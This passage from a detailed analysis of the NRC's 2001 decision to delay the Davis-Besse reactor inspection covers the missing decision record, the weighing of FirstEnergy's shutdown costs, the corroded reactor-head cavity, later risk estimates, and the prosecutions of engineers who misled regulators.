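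Meserve also defended the staff, writing that they did not know about the corrosion and that criticizing their judgment about cracks because of it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He was right about that. But the staff could have discovered the problem with the dedicated operator before they accepted the offer, and recorded their reasons that week, whatever the inspection later found.

### The missing record

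The staff had documented the order thoroughly, but nobody prepared a comparable record of the reasons for dropping it. The Inspector General asked for records of the private meeting and received no summary, attendance list, vote count or account of the discussion. The index of released records lists one page of handwritten notes dated November 28, but does not identify the meeting. The Inspector General also found no analysis, done before the NRC accepted the offer, of how much the commitments would reduce the risk.

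The staff turned to the five safety principles after the decision. On November 30, Lawrence Burkhart, who had helped draft the order, emailed John Zwolinski to explain why the principles were in that day's briefing. He wrote that the principles had supported the order and that, since the staff were no longer issuing it, they would discuss "how our assessment of these 5 principles has changed". NIRS, which quotes the email, argues that the assessment had hardly changed. The sequence is a problem either way, because an assessment made after the decision could not have guided it.

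The two drafts of the status note are the closest thing to an explanation from the time. The staff wrote that FirstEnergy's risk figures ranged from values the guidance accepts "with increased management attention" to one it would not normally permit, and that they believed the true value lay in between. They concluded, "after considerable deliberation and increased management attention", that they had sufficient information to let the plant run. Managers had given the decision that attention, but it could satisfy the guidance only if the risk was in the range where attention is enough.

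One draft also says the staff based the finding on the company's information and commitments, the results of earlier inspections, the knowledge of the staff and contractors, and "senior management input", but it does not explain how any of these supported the February 16 date. The other draft, whose conclusion matches the November 30 status report, leaves this list out.

In its acceptance letter of December 4, 2001, the NRC promised to document its safety rationale. It did so in December 2002, in an eight-page enclosure to a letter from Zwolinski, and called the delay an "oversight". By then workers had found the cavity, the inspection had shown that the cracks in the nozzles were small, and the Inspector General was investigating. The staff may have described their earlier reasoning faithfully, but a reader cannot tell which reasons they had in November 2001 and which occurred to them later.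 GAO concluded that it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because there was so little documentation and no specific guidance.

The Inspector General's fifth finding was that the staff had documented the basis for the order well but had not documented their reasons for accepting the offer. The staff also had not fully understood the commitments when they accepted them, according to the same finding. The Inspector General acknowledged that the decision "may have been based upon sound engineering judgment".

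This was the only one of the five findings that the Commission accepted, and it did so only in part. Meserve agreed that the staff should have documented the decision earlier and made sure that both sides understood the commitments in detail, and he directed Travers to prevent this from happening again. He called the rest misleading. Among other objections, he wrote that the staff had published their evaluation, "albeit belatedly". This does not answer the finding, which was about what the staff had written down when they made the decision.

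Meserve also wrote that the misunderstanding about the dedicated operator was quickly resolved and had not affected the risk assessment. This is plausible, because the range the staff showed the commissioners' assistants included no credit for any of the compensatory measures. But if the measures did not affect the assessment, it is hard to see why they mattered so much to the decision. Collins told the Inspector General that the staff had agreed the measures would let the plant keep running with adequate protection, and other staff said the decision was based on their analysis of those measures. Nobody at the NRC kept a record from that week showing how much the measures had influenced the decision.

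## Weighing the cost of a shutdown to the company

The missing record also makes it hard to tell how much the cost of a shutdown mattered to the staff. They knew about it because FirstEnergy had explained it to them throughout the fall. The Inspector General concluded that this cost was a large part of the reason for the delay, which the Commission flatly denied.

### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

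FirstEnergy's managers described to the Inspector General their arguments against stopping the plant for an inspection before the end of the year. The plant would have to stop again a few months later to refuel, and the crews and equipment for the inspection were hard to book. A shutdown might hurt northwestern Ohio's winter electricity supply. Inspectors would also receive more radiation than if they examined the nozzles during a refueling outage.

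FirstEnergy also said it could not get replacement fuel delivered before February 16. An inspection does not require new fuel, but the company wanted to inspect and refuel in a single outage. The NRC accepted February 16, the earliest date that would let the company avoid a second outage. That date came from the fuel delivery schedule, and the staff checked afterwards whether the cracks were likely to hold until then.

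According to an internal NRC memorandum of November 21, the day the order went to the commissioners, Saunders, a top company executive, told Collins that a shutdown before February would have a significant impact and that the plant would be better placed once it had fuel. In the Inspector General's summary of the memorandum, Saunders raises only cost and fuel. The account of his offer to shut down if the NRC telephoned comes from interviews held the following year.

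The company had told the NRC that an early shutdown could cause winter power shortages in Ohio, as CBS News reported in *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. But the *2002 State of the Market Report* (2003) by Potomac Economics, the independent monitor for the Midwest's grid operator, describes a region with power to spare. Companies had built many new plants after price spikes in 1998 and 1999, and reserves averaged about 20 percent, well above historical levels. Davis-Besse would have made up about 0.6 percent of the region's more than 150,000 megawatts of capacity. Prices were higher in summer than in winter, which suggests that supply was not tightest in winter.

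The argument that a shutdown would cause a power shortage was probably about the price of replacement power. A regional surplus does not rule out a local bottleneck, since power has to reach Toledo over particular lines. But Davis-Besse was off for the whole of the following winter, and FirstEnergy bought power to replace its output.

The argument about paying for two outages was sound, but FirstEnergy was partly responsible for its predicament. GAO reported that the company had put off modifying the structure over the reactor head for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost. The change would have made the nozzles easier to inspect. Without it, workers had to inspect and clean through small openings that GAO calls "mouse-holes". If FirstEnergy had made the change in the 1990s, it might have had inspection records good enough to justify waiting in 2001, or found the damage much sooner.

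### Who pays when a reactor stops

For most of the nuclear industry's history, state regulators set a power company's prices to cover its costs. If the NRC forced a plant to shut down, the owner could pass most of the expense on to its customers. With deregulation in the 1990s, companies began to compete on price, and the Inspector General noted that shareholders now bore more of the cost of a shutdown.

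Ohio began a five-year transition to a competitive electricity market on January 1, 2001, eleven months before the NRC staff finished the shutdown order. According to Rose and Bujimalla (2002), in a review of electricity markets, FirstEnergy had agreed to make 1,120 megawatts available to rival suppliers at prices set in advance. That is more than Davis-Besse's entire output. If the reactor stopped, the company could not raise those prices to pay for replacement power. FirstEnergy was also starting to lose customers to other suppliers, whose share of electricity sales in the area served by its subsidiary Toledo Edison rose from 5.6 percent in 2001 to 17 percent in 2002, according to Toledo Edison's *2003 Annual Report to Stockholders*.

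The long outage that followed the discovery of the cavity cost FirstEnergy's shareholders 47 cents a share in 2002, The Vindicator reported, and 56 cents in 2003 and 12 cents in 2004, according to the company's 2004 annual report. The company earned $1.39 a share in 2003 and would have earned about 40 percent more without the outage. Standard & Poor's included the outage among its reasons for lowering FirstEnergy's credit rating in December 2003.

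Making shareholders pay for a shutdown gives a company a stronger reason to resist one, but also a stronger reason to maintain the plant, because shareholders pay for long repairs too. In November 2001 the first incentive was stronger. The cost of an extra outage was immediate and fairly certain, while the cost of neglected maintenance was distant and nobody at the company had estimated it. Much of the harm from a reactor accident would also fall on people who own no shares, which is the main reason for having a regulator.

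### "Unnecessary regulatory burden"

While the industry was deregulating, the NRC made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" on the companies it oversees one of its four performance goals. It defined such a burden as any requirement beyond what is necessary and sufficient for reasonable assurance that the public will be protected.

Under this definition, cost is irrelevant to whether a reactor is safe enough. If the NRC lacks reasonable assurance, the measures needed to restore it are necessary, however expensive they are. A further requirement can count as unnecessary only once the NRC has that assurance. In 1987 a federal appeals court likewise held, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. The staff relied on the same distinction when they drafted the order, invoking the exception that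 spared them a cost analysis.

Collins similarly told the Inspector General that if the staff had flexibility and could lighten the burden while maintaining safety, "we should take that business case into consideration". He added that this was no different from any other decision, and that the staff weighed all four goals but always put safety first.

On November 21 he had written that he did not have reasonable assurance. Given that finding, a shutdown was a necessary burden, and its cost to the company was not a consideration. Eight days later he concluded that the plant could run until February. The dispute over cost is therefore about whether new safety information changed his conclusion in those eight days, or whether the expense made the staff readier to change it.

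### The first finding and the Commission's answer

The Inspector General's first finding was that the delay occurred "in large part" because the staff wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He accepted that the staff had acted in keeping with the goal of reducing burden, but found the result contrary to the bulletin's purpose, which was to have the most susceptible plants inspected in time.

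The Commission called this finding "incorrect" and treated it as the most important error in the report. It replied that the NRC considers other goals only after it has satisfied its duty to protect the public, and that the staff allowed the extension only after their unanimous vote on safety. In its account, safety and economics had not conflicted, so nobody could have put economics above safety. Representative Dennis Kucinich of Ohio disagreed, telling reporters that FirstEnergy and the NRC had "worked together to put profits above public safety".

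GAO reported that the agency's records contained no evidence "to support or refute" the finding. That carries little weight either way, because the records leave out the deliberations and so cannot show what mattered to the staff.

The Inspector General's case rests mainly on interviews. Staff told his investigators that they had considered the cost to all the affected plants when they wrote the bulletin. They said they knew FirstEnergy wanted to limit its losses, and one senior official said they had considered how much the company would lose if they ordered a shutdown and the inspection then found no cracks. A manager had already described an immediate shutdown as "punitive". This is good evidence that the staff considered the cost to the company, but it does not establish how much that cost influenced them.

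Some interviewees described the harm an order itself would do, apart from the cost of shutting down. One manager thought an order would shake outsiders' confidence in the nuclear industry's ability to make the right decisions. An engineer said it would give a company a "black eye", with bad local press, strained relations with the NRC and perhaps a lower credit rating. A voluntary shutdown on December 31 would have spared FirstEnergy nearly all of this. These worries help to explain why the staff preferred an agreement to an order, but not why they accepted a February shutdown.

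In the Commission's favor, the staff drafted the order even though they had been hearing about the company's costs since at least October. If cost had been decisive, they could have given way much earlier. Collins was also describing general policy in his remark about the business case, and he made safety an explicit condition.

Other facts count against the Commission's account of the sequence. The company named the date its fuel would arrive, and the staff considered whether they could accept it. If the staff had settled safety first, they would instead have worked out how long the reactor could safely run and then let the company choose a convenient date within that period. Even at the private meeting on November 28, the vote on whether to accept the offer came before the vote on whether the plant was likely to have an accident.

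If shutting down on December 31 had cost FirstEnergy nothing, the staff would have had no reason to let a reactor with a probable leak run for another seven weeks. In that sense the Inspector General was right that cost caused the delay. But the same is true of most extensions that regulators grant, including the months of grace that every plant got in August. The more serious charge is that cost led the staff to find the reactor safe enough when they would otherwise have found it unsafe. The timing gives some reason to suspect this, since Collins changed his conclusion without any new inspection of the plant. However, the staff also had a revised risk estimate and a shorter period to consider, and either could honestly have changed their minds, so the charge remains unproven.

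### What 47 days were worth

Neither the Inspector General nor the Commission put a figure on the cost they were arguing about. A rough one is easy to calculate. Running at full power from December 31 to February 16, Davis-Besse would produce:

882 megawatts × 24 hours × 47 days ≈ 995,000 megawatt-hours

Potomac Economics gives an average peak-hour electricity price of $25.58 per megawatt-hour for 2002 at the Cinergy hub, the most active trading point in the Midwest. This is probably too high for January and February, because power is cheaper at night and prices rose by more than 20 percent between February and December.

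A second estimate comes from the prices at which FirstEnergy had to offer power to its rivals in 2001, and a third from what it paid to replace Davis-Besse's output a year later. The company said in its earnings calls that replacement power cost $35 million in the fourth quarter of 2002 and $52 million in the first quarter of 2003. The table scales both figures to 47 days.

| Basis for the price | Per megawatt-hour | Value of 47 days |
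|---|---|---|
| Cinergy hub, peak hours, 2002 average | $25.58 | $25 million |
| FirstEnergy's 2001 prices to rival suppliers | $26.23 to $31.64 | $26 million to $31 million |
| Replacement power, fourth quarter of 2002 | About $18 | $18 million |
| Replacement power, first quarter of 2003 | About $27 | $27 million |

The delay was worth roughly $25 million in electricity, or a little over half a million dollars a day. By FirstEnergy's own conversion of Davis-Besse costs into earnings, that is about 5 cents a share, in a year when the company earned $2.95 a share before unusual charges. The amount was not trivial, but it did not threaten the company.

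This figure is also a rough upper limit on how much more electricity the plant could have lost under the order than under the offer. FirstEnergy could have shut down on December 31, inspected the nozzles, waited for its fuel and refueled, all in one outage. Restarting before refueling would have reduced the lost output but required paying for a second outage, and the company would presumably have chosen the cheaper option. The estimate leaves out the expense of keeping crews on site longer and does not subtract the savings on nuclear fuel the plant would not have burned.

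When workers found the cavity, FirstEnergy projected an outage of two to three months that would cost $15 million to $30 million. *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants*, a business school case by Allen, Simko and Cross (2009), reports that the outage lasted 26 months and cost $588.9 million. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported a cost of about $600 million for repairs and replacement power. That is about 23 times what the company gained by waiting.

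A shutdown order on December 31 would probably not have spared the company most of the $589 million. The acid had been corroding the steel for years, so workers would probably have found nearly the same cavity, and the long outage would have started seven weeks earlier. The $589 million is better compared with the cost of the platform modification and the thorough cleaning that might have prevented the damage.

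A fairer test of the delay sets the $25 million against the added risk of an accident. The staff's inputs put the added chance of core damage at 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the 47 days. Dividing the saving by this probability gives the cost an accident would need to have before the delay stopped paying for itself:

$25 million ÷ 0.000007 ≈ $3.6 trillion

Even at the top of the staff's probability range, an accident would have had to cost about $1.5 trillion for a shutdown to break even, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis using the staff's numbers would have favored waiting by a wide margin. But the staff's probability estimate left out corrosion and much else. If the true chance of core damage had been 1 in 1,000, the break-even cost would have been $25 billion, and a severe accident with a large release of radiation could well exceed that.

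Given this calculation, a staff member who believed the estimate could have supported the delay without any special sympathy for FirstEnergy. The calculation also shows why the law keeps cost out of decisions on adequate protection. Almost any single short delay looks worthwhile when the estimated weekly risk is tiny and nobody can check it, and an agency that reasoned this way every time would rarely shut down a reactor.

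### Cost in the NRC's mandate since 2024

Congress has since told the NRC to give more weight to the burden its regulation places on society. The ADVANCE Act, signed in July 2024, gave the agency a year to rewrite its mission statement to provide for efficient regulation that does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the Commission approved in January 2025 describes the NRC as protecting the public by enabling the safe use of nuclear technology through efficient and reliable licensing, oversight and regulation.

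President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order on reforming the NRC. It told the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment in its licensing and related regulatory functions. The order set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. As part of that revision, it asked for changes to reduce unnecessary burdens in the Reactor Oversight Process, the program through which the NRC inspects and grades running plants.

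Neither the ADVANCE Act nor the 2025 executive order addresses shutdown orders or changes the legal test for one. The act required the NRC's new mission to stay consistent with its existing duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection. An executive order cannot override a statute, so the 1987 ruling that cost is irrelevant to adequate protection still limits what the NRC can do under the 2025 order.

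They could still affect a shutdown decision in two indirect ways. First, the staff's knowledge of a plant comes largely from inspections, so a lighter inspection program would leave them with weaker evidence. Second, reasonable assurance is a judgment. An official who is sure that a reactor is unsafe cannot consider the value of its electricity, but Collins was not sure, and he changed his conclusion within eight days. A mandate that emphasizes the benefits of keeping reactors running would have the most influence in a case like his, where the evidence allows either answer and nobody has to write down which consideration decided it.

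## What the inspection found and what the regulator had been told

FirstEnergy shut Davis-Besse down on February 16, 2002, and scanned all 69 nozzles with ultrasound. On February 27 it told the NRC that cracks had gone through the walls of nozzles 1, 2 and 3, at the center of the reactor head. On March 5 workers were machining out the lower part of nozzle 3 when the cutting tool unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. They removed the tool and found that the nozzle had tilted and was resting against its neighbor, which meant some of the steel that should have held it upright was missing.

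The next day workers began removing the nozzle, while others used hot water to dissolve the boric acid on top of the head. They removed about 900 pounds of it and found a hole in the steel beside nozzle 3. The discovery took several days, which probably explains why the NRC and GAO date it differently.

### The cracks and the cavity

The NRC sent an inspection team to the plant on March 12 (NRC, 2002). The team's report confirmed cracks in five nozzles, three of which were leaking.

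| Nozzle | Cracks | Cracks through the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 axial | 2 |
| 2 | 8 axial, 1 circumferential | 5, all axial |
| 3 | 4 axial | 2 |
| 5 | 1 axial | 0 |
| 47 | 1 axial | 0 |

The circumferential crack, the kind the staff had feared, was just above the weld of nozzle 2. It extended about halfway through the wall and was far from severing the nozzle.

Four of the five cracked nozzles came from the same batch of Alloy 600 as nozzles that had cracked at Oconee Unit 3. FirstEnergy had spent the fall trying to show that Davis-Besse was different from its sister plants, but the metal in its central nozzles was a reason to expect cracking there too. One of its engineers had pointed this out in an email after the Oconee discovery.

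The cavity ran 5 to 7 inches downhill from nozzle 3 and was 4 to 5 inches wide. Within it, the acid had removed the full 6.63 inches of steel and left only the stainless steel liner, 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick. The pressure inside the reactor had pushed the liner up into the hole by about an eighth of an inch. The designers had included the liner to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure. The inspection team put the area of bare liner at about 30 square inches, though the NRC later used 16.5. The team also found a much smaller cavity, a quarter of an inch deep, beside nozzle 2.

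### How a small leak dissolved the steel

Nozzle 3 leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. The inspection team estimated that a gallon of reactor water carries about 0.03 pounds of boric acid, averaged over a fuel cycle. At that rate the leak would deposit nearly 400 pounds of acid a year. The 900 pounds on the head therefore roughly equals what the leak would have deposited since the spring 2000 refueling plus what workers had failed to remove then.

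The plant's instruments could not pick out a leak of this size because operators already had 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute of leakage they could not trace, and the amount fluctuated. But the leak was far larger than those at Oconee, where a cracked nozzle leaked less than a gallon a year. That difference probably explains why the heads at the sister plants were clean and dry under their few grams of powder.

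FirstEnergy's investigators thought that the crack in nozzle 3 had started around 1990 and gone through the wall between 1994 and 1996. Water then seeped into the narrow gap between the tube and the head, where it boiled and left boric acid behind. At reactor temperatures the acid can turn into a thick fluid that still holds some water and can be highly corrosive. In 1988 the NRC had cited corrosion of about 0.02 inches a year at 500°F but up to 4.8 inches a year on cooler metal. Water from a tiny leak dries at once on the hot head, but as the leak grows, the evaporating water cools the steel around it and more of the acid stays wet, so the corrosion speeds up.

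The investigators estimated that the cavity had grown by about two inches a year. In November 2001, the month the NRC made its decision, the Electric Power Research Institute published a test on a realistic mock-up of a nozzle, in which steel corroded by up to 2.37 inches a year. The reactor owners had been relying on a much lower estimate from 1993, when their engineers assumed that a leaking nozzle would remove at most 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year. The cavity at nozzle 3 was more than 100 cubic inches, which would have taken a century to form at that rate.

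The inspection team concluded that the corrosion had been under way for at least four years. FirstEnergy's own report on the causes, sent to the NRC in April 2002, put the start as early as 1996. But in February 2007 the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a study from Exponent, a consulting firm, for use in arbitration with its insurer. The study concluded that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the rust that workers had been finding around the plant since 1998, and the company had a financial interest in showing that the damage was sudden. The rust shows that steel was corroding by then, but not how fast the cavity grew in its last months.

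### How close the reactor came to an accident

The liner was holding back water at 2,165 pounds per square inch, and laboratory examination found a network of cracks in it about two inches long and up to 0.1 inches deep, or 40 percent of the liner's thickness. The NRC (2004) had engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory burst eleven disks of similar liner, eight of them with cracks cut into the surface. The cracked disks failed by tearing, at lower pressures than the agency's earlier calculations had implied, so the staff redid the calculations for Davis-Besse.

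| Question | Low (5th percentile) | Middle | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure at which the liner would fail, in pounds per square inch | 2,700 | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Further running time before it failed at normal pressure | 2 months | 5 months | 13 months |

On February 16 the liner could probably have withstood about 1.4 times the normal pressure. The cracks showed no sign of tearing, which supports that estimate. Estimates of how much longer the reactor could have run are much less certain. Nobody had measured how fast the cavity or the liner cracks were growing, so the staff had to rely on expert opinion, and they assumed that the cavity was still growing.

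The NRC correctly told reporters that the reactor would probably have run safely to the end of its planned cycle at the end of March. But at the 2000 refueling, FirstEnergy had restarted the plant with the damage hidden under boric acid. If it had done the same in the spring of 2002, the reactor would have had two more years to run, and the liner would very probably have failed within the first. Workers were led to the cavity by a scan of every nozzle, which FirstEnergy had agreed to only under the threat of an order.

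A hole in the liner would not by itself have melted the fuel. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the NRC describes a hole about eight inches across and says the emergency pumps were designed for a break about 20 times as large. It also judged that debris was unlikely to block the sump those pumps would draw from. But in September 2002 FirstEnergy found that loose paint and other debris could have blocked the sump screen. A month later the company found that even a little fibrous debris in the water could have destroyed the high-pressure pumps. Both weaknesses dated from the plant's construction.

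Since 1979, the NRC has had a program that ranks operating events by the chance that they would have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed. The NRC calls an event a *precursor* if that chance is above one in a million, and a *significant precursor* if it is at least one in a thousand.

NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery and assesses the damaged head, the sump and the pumps together. Rather than use the cavity's size when it was found, the analysts asked experts how large it might have been a year earlier and how fast it might have grown. They then simulated many possible histories and counted how often the head failed. Including the chance of losing a nozzle, they estimated about one chance in five that the reactor would lose coolant through its head during the year: 17 percent for a small break, 1.5 percent for a medium one and 3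 percent for a large one.

Large breaks contributed most of the risk of core damage. The analysts put the chance that debris would block the sump after a large break at 0.2, and the chance that operators would fail to recover from it at 0.8:

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.005

Adding the other accident sequences brought the total to 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170. This is more than 100 times the staff's November 2001 estimate of the added risk from running for a year. Spread evenly over the year, the total gives a risk of about 1 in 1,300 for the 47 days after December 31. The true share for those days was probably higher, because the cavity was at its largest then.

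The staff had put the chance of losing a nozzle at 2 percent a year, close to the later analysts' figure of about 1 percent. Nearly all of the difference in the totals came from the cavity, which the staff had left out, and from the sump and pumps, which they had assumed were sound. The analysts could not calculate a proper uncertainty range for the 1 in 170 figure, and in their trial runs the treatment of the sump made the largest difference.

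### What FirstEnergy told the NRC in the fall of 2001

The NRC's inspection also found irregularities in the company's letters, and the agency referred the irregularities to its investigators. *United States v. Geisen* (2010), a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Julia Smith Gibbons, reconstructs how the company wrote the letters. David Geisen was the plant's manager of design engineering.

Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had run the cleaning of the head in 2000, first drafted the section on past inspections for the company's reply to the NRC. He wrote that inspectors had looked at 95 percent of the nozzles. Prasoon Goyal, who had directed the 1996 inspection, questioned the figure, and Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". Rodney Cook, a contractor assembling the reply, asked what that meant, and Siemaszko answered 90 percent. Goyal objected again because he knew how much acid had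 blocked the view. In its September 4 letter, the company told the NRC that the two-inch gap under the insulation "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal thought the letter overstated the past work but eventually signed the cover sheet.

On September 28 the NRC urged the company to shut down early, and by Geisen's account the site vice president was "very upset". Geisen and other managers then became more involved. In a call on October 3, Geisen told the NRC that the company had inspected the whole head and that acid had hidden only five or six nozzles. Later that month the company sent the NRC a table of what inspectors had seen at each refueling. Melvin Holmberg, an NRC inspector, checked the videotapes for the trial. The company had claimed that 65, 50 and 45 nozzles were visible in 1996, 1998 and 2000. Holmberg found 51, 43 and 23, of which only 28, 18 and 5 were visible well enough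 to count as a qualified examination.

The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy's safety case depended on it. If the nozzles were sound in the spring of 1996, no leak could have started earlier. The company calculated that a crack would then need seven and a half years to reach a dangerous size, which would have made the reactor safe until late 2003. This argument did not cover the four central nozzles that the company admitted it had never seen, and the cavity was beside one of them. The company had argued that these four fitted too tightly to let a leak reach the surface. The NRC's team later called this unrealistic, because the calculated tightness was at most 25 millionths of an inch, less than a tenth of ordinary manufacturing variation.

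On October 30 the company sent photographs that Geisen's captions described as "representative" of the head. None showed the largest deposits. One caption stated that someone had verified that a pile of acid was not wet or active, but prosecutors showed that nobody had. On November 8 Geisen played extracts from the inspection tapes to NRC staff. Allen Hiser testified that Geisen used the remote control to skip forward and declined to show the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". Geisen maintained that he had played the whole 1996 tape. On November 14 Siemaszko met the staff to assure them that the inspections had been good enough. When Hiser watched the same tapes in 2002, he saw far more boric acid than he had expected.

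These statements probably affected the staff's view of the nozzles less than the company had hoped. Collins had already written in the draft order that the past inspections might reveal little or nothing, and the staff's risk estimate gave them little or no credit. The claims about cleaning did more harm. FirstEnergy wrote that workers had washed the head in 2000 "to the extent possible", to leave it clean for the next inspection. The NRC later said it had thought the old deposits were gone, and staff who believed this had no reason to ask what was under them.

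### The rust

Engineers at the plant had years of warnings. The company's boric acid procedure stated that white deposits were usually harmless and that rust-colored ones meant corrosion.

| When | What workers found | How the company explained or handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1996 | Patches of acid on the head, one stained brown | Goyal reported that he could see only 50 to 60 percent of the head; managers thought cracked nozzles unlikely |
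| Spring 1998 | Rust-brown acid over much of the center | "Old deposits", cleaned as well as access allowed |
| May to November 1999 | Yellow-brown material clogging the filters of the air monitors | Installed large air filters and moved the sampling points |
| June and July 1999 | Rust-colored acid on the containment's air coolers | Surface corrosion of the coolers themselves |
| Spring 2000 | Brown "lava-like" acid more than an inch thick, which workers broke up with crowbars | Leaking joints above the head |

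The clearest sign should have been the filters, which workers had normally changed once a month but by November 1999 sometimes had to change every day or two. That month, an outside laboratory told the company that the material on the filters contained iron oxide, probably came from a very small steam leak, and did not look like ordinary rust from a bare surface. Plant staff searched the containment building several times without finding the source.

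Plant staff blamed the joints above the head because those joints had leaked for years. But they found no leaking joints in 1996 and only one in 1998, while acid kept building up on the head, so it had to be coming from somewhere else. Staff also believed, from industry studies, that the central nozzles were the least likely to crack and that dry acid did not harm hot steel. Each belief had some support, and together these beliefs led staff to attribute every new sign to a problem they already knew about. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the acid alone should have raised an alarm in 1998, since the design did not allow it to be there.

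In 2000 Siemaszko placed a hold on the head, so the plant could not restart until somebody dealt with the deposits. Geisen lifted the hold, saying workers would clean off all the acid first. The tape made after the cleaning shows a thick brown layer still surrounding the central nozzles.

The NRC had seen some of this too. In April 2000 workers had filed condition report 2000-0782, with photographs of rust-colored acid that had run out of the openings at the base of the head. One of them is on NIRS's *Davis-Besse Images* page. GAO found the company had shown such a photograph to the NRC's resident inspector, who works at the plant full time. The Inspector General, Hubert Bell, opened a second inquiry, into the 2000 refueling, and the agency released the findings in October 2003.

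Collins (2004), in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, listed Bell's five findings and the agency's answers. Bell found that two resident inspectors, and possibly a third inspector, reviewed the condition report without recognizing its significance and did not pass it on to their managers in the regional office. The regional managers had their own inspection reports on recurring acid leaks at the plant, but sent nobody during the refueling to check that the company had fixed them. As a result, nobody at headquarters considered the condition report in November 2001.

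Collins, by then a deputy executive director of the agency, accepted that improvements were needed and described the problem at Davis-Besse as "an institutional failure on the part of the NRC". In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) agreed with that description but objected that the planned remedies concentrated on boric acid and missed the communication failures. He thought the inspectors would have understood the photographs if headquarters had told them about its own work on leaks and corrosion.

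Better communication might not have stopped the reactor. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a good performer in those years, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

### Penalties and prosecutions

In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay a further $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) calls the $28 million the largest fine ever imposed on a nuclear plant operator. Together the payments come to about $33 million, somewhat more than the value of the electricity generated during the seven-week delay but far less than the cost of the long shutdown.

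A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Cook the same month for concealing facts from the NRC and making false statements to it. Goyal and three other employees signed agreements that spared them prosecution. Prosecutors had offered Geisen a similar agreement, but it required him to admit that he had knowingly deceived the NRC, and he refused.

| Person | Outcome |
|---|---|
| David Geisen | Convicted on three of five counts in October 2007; conviction upheld in July 2010 |
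| Andrew Siemaszko | Convicted on three counts at a separate trial; conviction upheld in July 2010 |
| Rodney Cook | Acquitted in October 2007 |
| Prasoon Goyal and three others | Deferred prosecution |

According to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), Geisen received four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine. He could not work for any NRC license holder during his probation.

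Geisen agreed at trial that the statements were false, but said he had not known this when he made them and had relied in good faith on colleagues with first-hand knowledge. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him for *deliberate ignorance* if he had been aware of a high probability that the statements were false, but not for carelessness or foolishness. Geisen argued on appeal that this instruction let them convict him for negligence. The trial judge had called it "a close case", but two of the three appeals judges upheld all the convictions, and the third dissented in part. The majority found enough evidence that he had known, including testimony that he watched the tapes in August 2001, and enough that he had chosen not to find out.

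Geisen then asked the Supreme Court to consider the question of deliberate ignorance. Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer (2010) argued in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* that the jury instruction on it was proper and that any error in giving it was harmless, and the conviction stood. Siemaszko challenged the evidence and the jury instructions in his own appeal, which Gibbons (2010) rejected in *United States v. Siemaszko* on the same day as Geisen's.

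The trials settled what individuals had done but explained less about why the company's account was wrong. No one above Geisen's level stood trial. His supervisor, Steve Moffitt, testified that managers considered the consequences of shutting down in December "quite severe" and listed fuel, cost, morale and a Christmas outage among them. FirstEnergy dismissed Siemaszko and Goyal in September 2002 for their part in the letters. They were also the two engineers who had put on record that the acid was preventing proper inspections.

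### Was the criticism only hindsight?

In his letter of January 2003, Meserve dismissed criticism based on the corrosion as hindsight. He also wrote that the cracks found in 2002 were within the range the staff had predicted and that none was an immediate hazard, and he said this validated the staff's judgment. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because the small cracks and the cavity were found in the same outage. If the commissioners could cite the cracking on nozzle 2 to defend the decision, critics could also cite the cavity beside nozzle 3.

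The claim about the cracks is nevertheless largely correct. Five nozzles had cracks and three of them leaked, but none was close to breaking off. These findings support the staff's view of the nozzles better than the absence of an accident does, because the inspectors could see how far the cracks had gone.

But the staff had also predicted that the reactor was probably leaking, and the inspection confirmed that it was. The NRC says on its questions page that it would have required a shutdown if it had known of any leak through the pressure boundary. The commissioners' defense therefore works only if a known leak requires a shutdown and a probable leak does not, which was the point in dispute with Long and the Inspector General.

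The hindsight argument is strongest for the people who estimated the risk. The sister plants had no corrosion, the industry's studies predicted little corrosion, and FirstEnergy had misled the estimators about the state of the head. The argument is much weaker as a defense of the agency. Nineteen months before the decision, NRC inspectors had reviewed photographs of rust running out of the reactor head, and agency staff had concluded in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the steel. To connect these facts, someone at headquarters had to ask the inspectors at the plant what the head had looked like.

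### What a December shutdown would have changed

At a corrosion rate of two inches a year, the cavity would have grown by about a quarter of an inch in the seven weeks after December 31, so inspectors would have found almost the same damage if the reactor had shut down by that date.

Workers would probably have found the cavity at nozzle 3 under the draft order too. A visual examination could have satisfied the order, but workers would first have had to clean the acid off the head thoroughly. The cavity opened at the top of the head, so anyone who cleaned the steel would have seen it. Nuclear Engineering International noted in 2002 that the smaller cavity, at nozzle 2, seemed to have started below the surface, where a visual examination might miss it.

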